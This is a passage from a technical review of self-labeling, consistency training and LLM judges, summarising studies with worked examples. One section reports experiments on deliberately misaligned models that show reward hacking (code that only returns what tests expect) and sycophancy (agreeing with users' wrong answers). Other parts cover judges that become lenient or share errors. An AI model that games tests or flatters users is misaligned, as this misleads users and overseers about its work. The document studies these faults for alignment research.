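Coherent answers also take few bits to describe, which limits how misleading a small test can be. If $N$ of the questions have true labels, then with high probability, accuracy on those differs from accuracy on all questions by at most about $\sqrt{\text{bits}/N}$. With 1,000 true labels, this limit is about 21 percentage points for answers that take 40 bits to describe, but a nearly useless 63 points for answers that take 400 bits.

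This theorem requires true labels, which internal coherence maximization doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining provides the equivalent of those labels, but their argument is heuristic. They do prove that a model closer to the process that generated the data gives a better lower bound on worst-case accuracy, which favors measuring coherence with a pretrained model. They acknowledge that another method could do better on typical problems.

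Their experiments are small. In one, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics questions, using its current answers to the other questions as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% across individual runs, typically around the twentieth round, so continuing to increase coherence after that lost much of the gain. In some cases the text also became unnatural.

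In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned the misleading solutions higher probability individually, but they were less coherent as a group than the honest ones. This is encouraging for using coherence against deception, though wrong solutions from a model with one consistent misconception might not be less coherent.

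Qiu and colleagues also compared coherence with the ratings of eight models on LMArena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer. Larger pretrained models gave the most favorable trend, and larger chat models gave the least favorable. The researchers interpret this as evidence about truthfulness, but LMArena votes also measure what pleases readers.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a guarantee that needs no true labels. It applies to changes that should leave the answer the same, such as rewording a question. Among the models that treat both versions of each question alike, take the one closest to the current model. If the ideal model also treats them alike, then

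$$D(\text{ideal}, \text{new}) \le D(\text{ideal}, \text{old}) - D(\text{new}, \text{old}),$$

where $D$ is a measure of difference such as the average squared difference. This is the same geometry as Charikar and colleagues' right triangle.

Suppose two wordings of a yes-or-no question are equally common, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.2 for the other. The closest consistent model gives 0.4 for both. The average squared distance from the ideal probability of 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.36, as guaranteed. But the correct answer, which was the likelier one for the first wording, is now the less likely one for both. Training on the likelier answer would then push the probability of the correct one toward zero. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers averaging the probabilities but not choosing the likelier answer as a label.

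The guaranteed gain is larger when the model's answers to the two wordings differ more. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording gains nothing, because it is already consistent. The guarantee also weakens if the two wordings have different ideal answers, as questions about your own wifi and your neighbor's do. Someone has to decide which changes to a prompt shouldn't change the answer, and that decision adds information from outside the model.

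Preferences can contradict each other even for a single prompt. A judge might prefer answer A to B with a probability of 0.9, B to C with 0.8, and C to A with 0.6. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, treat the least confident preference in such a cycle as a mistake and train on the others. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, this raised the share of safe responses from Llama-2-7b-chat from 65.8% to 90.0%, but training on the most confident pairs without looking for cycles raised it to 86.0%. For Vicuna-7B, the share rose from 7.9% to 21.7%, compared with 21.2% when training on random pairs. On a different set of requests, resolving contradictions beat the best alternative by about five points for both models.

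### When the stable behavior is a fault

If agreement reinforces whatever is stable, it could reinforce a stable fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by creating 108 deliberately misaligned models and training them to be more consistent. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave each fine-tuned version one of four faults:

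- **Reward hacking:** cheating on a task, for example by writing a program that only returns the outputs its tests expect.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behavior that follows training on a narrow kind of bad advice, here risky financial tips.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance."
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem.

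Five of the seven consistency methods had the model label new prompts and then fine-tuned it on those labels. The other two trained it directly to respond to a biased prompt as it does to a clean one. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the fault appeared for models of up to 20 billion parameters. A negative number is an improvement. The last row is a control with no consistency method.

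| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most probable of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Write answers in three ways and keep the one a ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revise a first draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
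| Score an answer and add the score to it | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Match the output for the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Match the activations for the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Train on one answer, always taking the likeliest next word | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani mainly counted the runs in which each fault decreased. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in only 25%. On a separate benchmark of forbidden requests, average harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

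The two clean-prompt methods may have had large effects because they damaged the models' general abilities, including the ability to cheat. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with these methods scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%.

Earlier studies had used clean prompts successfully against sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to their starting models, whose answers to clean prompts often contained the fault. An answer to a clean prompt is a good label only if it is free of the fault that training is meant to remove. But this explanation seems incomplete, because a clean prompt in the divisor problems contains no user's answer to agree with. Damage to the models' mathematical ability could also have made them worse at correcting users.

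Africa and Mani predict when selecting among answers makes a fault more common. They consider a method that draws $k$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. They prove that if $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and this likelihood never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never increases, the selected answer is at most as likely to show the fault as a random one, and this likelihood never rises as $k$ grows. The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

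Suppose half of all answers get a high score, and 40% of those are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the rest. A random answer is sycophantic 30% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score seven times out of eight, so it is sycophantic 37.5% of the time. With more candidates, the rate approaches 40%. This effect is closely related to Young's covariance condition, with a fault in place of a value.

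Selection explained little of the overall effect. In most cases, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores, and selection can't change the frequency of a fault by more than that. For reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, using a single candidate worked about as well as, or better than, choosing among up to 16. The control in the table also reduced reward hacking without any selection.

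The average update from a model's ordinary samples is zero, but the model wrote these labels with less randomness than usual, revised them or added scores to them. Africa and Mani conclude that this difference from the model's normal writing is probably the main cause, though they don't claim a complete causal explanation. The source of the labels also mattered. Replacing half of them with labels from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced reward hacking further, but labels from the much stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct removed most of the benefit.

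Sycophancy is a partial exception. The control left it almost unchanged, while four of the five labeling methods increased it by 4 to 8 points. When an outside reward model chose among the answers, sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. Selecting or revising answers may contribute to the increase, but the control also used less randomness than most of the methods, and only one direct comparison with the control was statistically significant.

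Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a single, stable strategy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two Llama models of different sizes labeled the same prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If stability explains persistence, a fault that is inconsistent in a small model could become entrenched in a larger one that carries it out more consistently. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking did increase in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment decreased in all ten. Those runs used only one random seed, so the reversal is tentative.

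Averaged over the five labeling methods, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but reduced it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. On reward hacking, the two versions improved about equally, by 16.0 and 14.9 points. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects against the increase in sycophancy. A ceiling effect could also contribute. The sycophantic models already agreed with 78% of wrong answers on average before consistency training, and if the instruction-tuned version started closer to 100%, it had less room to get worse.

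## What alignment tuning does to the difference

Consistency training made a base Llama model much more sycophantic but barely changed its instruction-tuned version, so earlier tuning can affect what a model learns from its own labels. The judge in Bai and colleagues' main experiments was a pretrained model with no assistant training, but laboratories now use tuned assistants to judge their own responses. These assistants have already been trained on preferences much like those they apply as judges, so their labels may add little to what they already do.

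A small training step helps when score and true value have a positive covariance over the responses the model writes. This covariance is a product,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,s) = \rho\,\sigma_V\,\sigma_s,$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_s$ measure how much the responses vary in value and in score, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Tuning can use it up by three routes:

- Responses can become too alike for a judge to choose among, which shrinks $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_s$.
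- The remaining faults can be ones the judge shares, which lowers $\rho$ or makes it negative.
- The judge can grow lenient and score nearly everything highly, which shrinks $\sigma_s$.

Freezing the judge prevents leniency but does nothing about shared errors, and more varied responses don't help if the judge prefers the wrong ones.

### How the generator absorbs the judge's scores

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training at its optimum multiplies each response's starting probability $\pi_{ref}(y)$ by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and divides by a constant $Z$, which makes the new probabilities $\pi_{new}(y)$ add up to one. Solving for the score gives

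$$r(y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi_{new}(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \tau \ln Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the difference between two responses' scores equals $\tau$ times the change in their log odds. Anyone with both models could therefore recover the judge's ranking without the judge.

Direct preference optimization relies on this identity and treats the log ratio as an implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used the log ratio as a judge, and training on its labels produced better models than training on labels from the same model prompted to give scores. A tuned model can therefore supply two sets of labels, and they don't always agree.

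In the wifi example, a generator that starts at even odds refuses 90% of the time after one full round of training. If each later round starts from the model the previous one produced, the rate rises to 98.8% after the second round and 99.9% after the third. The gains shrink from 40 points to 9 to 1, although the judge remains equally accurate. A shrinking gain can therefore be a sign of success, and it is a problem only when many faults remain.

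Training can also go beyond what the labels support. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the optimum greatly overrepresents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two equally common phrasings. The gap in score is ln 1.5, and with $\tau = 0.1$, the setting Yuan and colleagues used, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the phrasing that 40% preferred almost disappears. Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the effect is weaker in practice.

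### The same judge, before and after training

A judge can become misleading without changing. For example, suppose a generator writes three kinds of response, and training multiplies the probability of each by $e^{3s}$, where $s$ is the judge's score.

| Response | True value | Judge's score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 40% | 66% |
| Obviously faulty | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4% |
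| Subtly faulty | 0 | 1.2 | 10% | 30% |

In this example, the covariance equals the share of good responses multiplied by one minus the average score. Before training it is 0.40 × (1 − 0.52), or +0.19. Afterwards it is 0.66 × (1 − 1.02), or about −0.01. The judge always scored responses with subtle faults higher than good ones, but this had little effect on the covariance until training removed the obvious faults, which had been the majority.

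The covariance reaches zero when subtle faults outnumber obvious ones by five to one, at a multiplier of about $e^{2.7s}$. Further training reduces the share of good responses to 55% at $e^{6s}$ and to its starting value of 40% at $e^{9s}$. The average score rises throughout. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues with the same pattern, in which the score from a learned reward model kept rising after the true reward had leveled off or fallen.

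Given a good response and a randomly chosen faulty one, the judge picks the good one 83% of the time before training and 12% afterwards. A developer who tested the judge on responses collected before training would still measure 83%.

A judge that scored subtle faults at 0.5 would have a covariance of +0.13 on the same final responses, so those responses still contain differences that another judge could use. If the original judge had scored subtle faults at 0.9, the covariance would have shrunk to 0.05 without ever turning negative. Shared errors slow learning when the judge penalizes a fault too little but still scores it below a good response, and they reverse learning when it scores the fault higher.

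### Responses that are too alike

Many studies have found that tuned models write less varied text. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman of how many plausible next steps a model has as it writes. The number was about 12 for base models and 1.2 for aligned ones.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained three versions and released each one after every stage. Think learned from the written reasoning of two other models, Instruct learned from more varied sources, and RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table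 gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning removed 4 points of diversity from Think and 23 from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to data, because Think had little diversity left to lose by that stage. The versions are not fully separate, however, because Instruct's first stage started from the Think model after it had been trained to imitate examples. That stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

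*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also disputes that imitation always narrows a model. Some models' outputs start out more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. The paper accepts that preference optimization reduces diversity, partly because human annotators tend to favor responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. Even a reward model that predicted human preferences perfectly would therefore favor conventional responses.

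Some of the lost variety would not have helped a judge because it consisted of wrong answers, and removing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing accounted for 38% of the loss on short Python programs and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. If all correct answers are equally good, this narrowing does not hurt a judge, since it had no reason to choose between them.

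The loss of diversity matters more for open-ended tasks. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. On creative writing, 16 stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with about 2.6 from the tuned models. The tuned models' stories won over 97% of comparisons with the base model's. But the variety of words in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two such stories differ mainly in wording, so a judge's labels comparing them may mostly teach style.

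In self-rewarding training, this loss of variety builds up. For a pair with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, direct preference optimization changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l).$$

If the responses are nearly identical, the two terms nearly cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the size of the difference between them is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own labels over several rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its initial size.

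In their remedy, the current model scores seven of its own responses and seven from the model before any self-labeling, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. The next version of the model, after brief training, also writes candidates for the preferred response. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, which took a similar amount of compute.

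The judge could therefore still provide useful labels when given more varied responses to compare. But Wang and colleagues changed both responses in each pair, so the benefit didn't come from the older responses alone. Pairing new responses with old ones could also reward any difference between the two models, such as response length. The results also rely on evaluation by language models.

### What happens from round to round

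In the original self-rewarding experiment, the judge improved in each round. M1 is the model before any self-labeling, and M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Response length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
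| Natural Questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

These results count against the idea that preference tuning makes a judge worse. However, human rankings improved the judge more than its own labels did. A model trained only to follow instructions agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding examples of grading, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered to match human rankings, raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-labeling then added 3 points.

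The judge's test also used a fixed set of responses from an existing dataset, not the latest model's own. In the constructed example, the judge would have been 83% accurate on such a test both before and after training. It is unknown whether M3 judged its own responses as well as M1 judged its own. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually but ran only three iterations.

Part of the improvement may be due to response length. When *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* repeated self-rewarding training with a prompted judge, the win rate rose by about 10%, but the length-corrected win rate showed no such improvement.

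*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) ran five alignment cycles and compared each model's assessment of its own safety with GPT-4o-mini's assessment. The two assessments mostly followed the same trend but diverged for Meditron-8B and Mistral-7B. As models refused more requests, their confidence in those refusals did not fully match GPT-4o-mini's assessment. Improvements tended to level off after the early cycles.

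Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose equations for this leveling off. Let $U_s$ be the average negative log-probability a model gives its ordinary responses, and $U_v$ the same for responses it selects with its own scores. Lower values count as better. If the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both kinds of improvement, then in the simplest case

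$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha G, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta G, \qquad G(t) = G(0)\,e^{-(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

Ordinary responses improve by a total of $G(0)\,\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$. If they improve twice as fast as selected ones, the total is twice the initial gap, so the size of that gap limits how much they can improve. These exponential curves fit the data well. But the gap closes because the equations assume that $\alpha > \beta$, and they describe a model's confidence, which can rise even when the model is wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that limited help from a different verifier was about as useful late in training as early on.

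The older *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how often a model's two roles agree, by having models write answers and then judge them. A judge that approves of everything would always agree with its own answers, so for some tasks the researchers asked for a deliberately wrong answer half the time. For others, they asked which of two texts was better and shuffled the order. GPT-4's two roles agreed 76% of the time.

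Fine-tuning Alpaca-30B on only the cases where its answering and judging roles agreed raised agreement from 65% to 86%, then 93%, then 94% over three rounds. Without any human labels, the quality of its answers improved by about 15% and the accuracy of its judgments by 6% to 9%. Training on all the cases, without this filter, left agreement at 63%. Disagreement between the roles was therefore useful for deciding which answers to leave out. Once the roles agree 94% of the time, the filter removes almost nothing, and any wrong answers that the judge accepts stay in the training data.

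### A judge that grows lenient

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the judge stays fixed while it labels a round of data. If the generator and judge share weights that change together, training can raise the reward simply by making the judge easier to please. For a model with weights $\theta$, the average reward changes by

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)].$$

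The first term makes high-scoring responses more common. The second raises the scores of responses the model already writes, whether or not they are good. Even if an algorithm leaves out the second term, updates meant for the generator can change the judge because the two share weights.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Command R7B, an assistant model from Cohere. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items the judge said a response met. A program could check the actual requirements, so the researchers had a reliable test, IFEval, that they never used as a reward in training. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the model met every requirement.

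| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The same weights, updated together | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The same weights, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |

Dash and colleagues call the failure in the second row "always-yes collapse." Measured reward rose while performance fell by 19 points. Freezing the judge prevented the collapse, but in this case the model, which had already been through alignment tuning, still didn't get better at following instructions by learning from its own judgments. Judges from another family raised its score by 8 to 10 points. Those judges were also larger, so their advantage didn't come only from belonging to a different family.

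The safeguards included a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed overall. The model also judged each item eight times and combined the verdicts. It kept training as a judge, partly on its own confident verdicts and partly on examples with known labels, so the gain of 3 points depended on some outside information. Adding the model's verdicts on its latest responses raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%, and taking eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

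The form of the question also made a large difference. GPT-OSS-20B had a Youden's index of 0.14 when it judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged one requirement at a time. A judge that seems to have little left to contribute may do better with narrower questions.

### What post-training did to 37 models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model solved the problems and then judged solutions written by itself, by other models in its family and by models from other families. The study counted base and tuned versions as different families.

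Their main measure, verifier gain, is calculated like Song and colleagues' gap, as the accuracy of accepted solutions minus that of all solutions. It estimates the benefit of drawing solutions until the verifier accepts one. In actual tests with up to ten draws, it predicted the improvement well. If $a$ is the generator's accuracy, $J$ is the verifier's Youden's index and $A$ is the share of solutions it accepts, the definition works out to

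$$\text{gain} = \frac{a(1-a)\,J}{A}.$$

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging themselves and most from a judge from another model family. More accurate models did not gain more from self-verification. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

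Similarity helps explain this. Across 132 pairs of different models, the more alike two models' solutions to the same problems were, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. Between families, greater similarity also went with a smaller verifier gain. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the other model's text, gave the same pattern.

One study compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 to examine the effect of post-training. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When judging their own solutions, the tuned models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. They improved substantially at judging solutions from other model families, especially Qwen3.

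The lower gain doesn't by itself mean that self-judgment got worse. The factor $a(1-a)$ shrinks as a generator becomes very accurate, as in these invented cases:

| Generator's accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 21.8 points |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 3.1 points |

The difference falls mostly because there are fewer mistakes to remove. This also complicates comparisons between model families, because a strong model that judges others often judges weaker models, which make more mistakes for it to catch.

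The rise in accepted mistakes is better evidence that the signal got worse, but it could mean either that the judge became more lenient or that the remaining mistakes were harder for it to catch. In the constructed example, a judge that accepts any response scoring 1 or more would accept 17% of faulty responses before training and 88% afterwards, with no change in leniency. Lu and colleagues' results for other families favor the second explanation, since a judge that had become more lenient in general should have become worse at judging every model's responses. The tuned Qwen models apparently became better judges, but their own remaining mistakes were unusually hard for them to detect.

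Some models also check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait," which are only a rough sign of real checking. They found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification, perhaps because they had already corrected the mistakes they could find.

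This study is about reasoning post-training, not preference tuning. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Because they compared finished models, they could not isolate the effect of any preference-tuning stage. All of their problems had answers that a program could check.

### Training that preserves or improves judgment

Training a model to write better answers doesn't have to reduce its ability to judge them, and the two skills can be trained separately. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it could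 not score well by approving everything. The first two columns of results give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last three give accuracy at judging solutions by a different model.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
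| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to judge made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. It also shortened their solutions, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging. A developer who improves a tuned model's judgment could therefore expect some improvement in its answers too. However, the labels came from reference solutions rather than from the models themselves, and Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics.

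*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that the effect on judgment depends on the training tasks and on what the judge reads. Its experiments applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to imitate examples. When the judge read a model's full reasoning and answer, its average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 91.1 after training on tasks that required using tools, and 58.1 after training on five kinds of task at once. When the judge read only the final answer, the same mixed training raised its score from 71.8 to 73.9.

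The largest drop was on instructions such as "write three bullet points," where the judge's score with full reasoning fell from 72.3 to 27.5. The paper suggests that the judge read the plan in the reasoning and approved without checking whether the answer carried it out. But the model met these requirements 93.5% of the time, so if the judge's score is plain accuracy, a judge that approved everything would have scored 93.5. In that case, this judge must have rejected most of the correct responses or failed to give a usable verdict, and leniency doesn't explain the drop after tuning.

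Tuning can also widen the gap again. In the experiments with invented facts, recognition lasted longer than recall after training moved on to other facts, and it persisted best in larger models and in those trained longer on the original facts. Davidson and colleagues point out that training loss does not show when such a gap opens or closes. When tuning has widened the gap in this way, self-labeling might recover lost abilities, but it would not add new ones.

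### The untested claim about preference tuning

The claim that alignment tuning uses up the information in a model's own labels combines findings from different settings. Olmo 3's preference tuning reduced variety, but nobody measured its judgment at each stage. Qwen's post-training made it worse at catching its own mistakes, but mainly through rewards for correct answers. Command R7B learned nothing from a frozen copy of itself, but there was no base version for comparison, so earlier tuning may not be the reason. Yuan and colleagues' preference-tuned judge, by contrast, agreed with people more often, though not in a test on its own latest responses.

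None of these experiments tests whether preference tuning by itself makes a model's own labels less informative about what people want. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's judgments with human ones immediately before and after that stage, both on a shared set of responses and on the responses each version writes. They would then train each version on its own labels. If the tuned version gained less, they would still need to check whether it had fewer faults to correct. Olmo 3's released checkpoints make this experiment possible.

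## Testing self-generated labels before training on them

A developer can learn about the accuracy of a model's labels by comparing them with other models' labels for the same examples. If three labelers make independent errors, the developer can work out each one's accuracy from their rates of agreement, without any true labels. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979.

The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no questions with equally many true answers of each kind. Let labeler $i$ have accuracy $a_i$ on both kinds, so that its Youden's index is $J_i = 2a_i - 1$. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, which rearranges to

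$$2A_{12} - 1 = J_1 J_2.$$

Three labelers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third gives

$$J_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose the accuracies are 80%, 75% and 70%. The developer doesn't know this and sees only the agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement $A$ | $2A-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 65% | 0.30 |
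| First and third | 62% | 0.24 |
| Second and third | 60% | 0.20 |

The formula gives $J_1^2 = 0.30 \times 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36$, so $J_1$ is 0.6 and the first labeler is right 80% of the time. The same calculation recovers accuracies of 75% and 70% for the other two.

Two labelers would not be enough, because 65% agreement also fits a perfect labeler paired with one that is right 65% of the time. Even with three, the correct square root could be the negative one. Labelers with accuracies of 20%, 25% and 30% would agree exactly as often as labelers with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, so the developer has to know that the labelers are better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data when labelers are weak. If the second and third each had a $J$ of 0.05, they would agree on 50.125% of examples, and distinguishing that from 50% would take more than 100,000 examples.

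Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the idea to more classes and to losses that depend on a model's probabilities. They tested it on pictures of digits, each assembled from three different images of the same digit so that the three views were independent. The method accurately estimated a classifier's error on pictures much dimmer than its training pictures. The views also need to be independent only within each subtype of a class, such as one way of writing a 4, if the labelers' outputs are detailed enough to tell the subtypes apart, which a bare "yes" or "no" usually isn't. They left open whether the method could work when the views are not completely independent.

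### When one labeler copies another

Now replace the second labeler with a copy of the first. The copies agree on 100% of examples, and each agrees with the third labeler on 62%. The formula gives

$$J_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.24}{0.24} = 1,$$

so the estimated accuracy of both copies is 100%, when they are really right 80% of the time. The third labeler's estimate falls from 70% to 62%, because the method treats every disagreement with the copies as its mistake.

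Partial copying causes a smaller version of the same error. If three labelers are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine judges, then any two of them agree on about 74% of examples, and the method estimates their accuracy at 85%.

In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Weighting the judges by the Dawid–Skene method or by their accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, even if it is wrong.

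Using several judges, checking that they agree, or reversing the order of the responses won't remove a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. Models' ratings of verbosity also correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

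Gorbett and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only unlabeled verdicts. They consider pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, the developer can tell that they share an error without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models accept only "larger," the developer can't detect the error from their verdicts, which would look the same if "larger" were true. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound, which uses disagreement to limit error, also misses this kind of shared error unless independence holds.

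Contradictions therefore show the minimum rate at which models share errors, but they don't give a useful maximum. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes," 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions proved errors in only 2% to 11%. The check is weakest for models trained to be consistent, which may hardly ever contradict themselves even if they are often wrong.

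Some newer methods try to account for dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) allows for hidden factors that influence several judges, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the connections between judges directly. Both could give better estimates than assuming independence, but the improvement depends on assuming what form the dependence takes. The verdicts alone can't establish whether flattery is good if every judge prefers it.

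### What a few hundred trusted labels add

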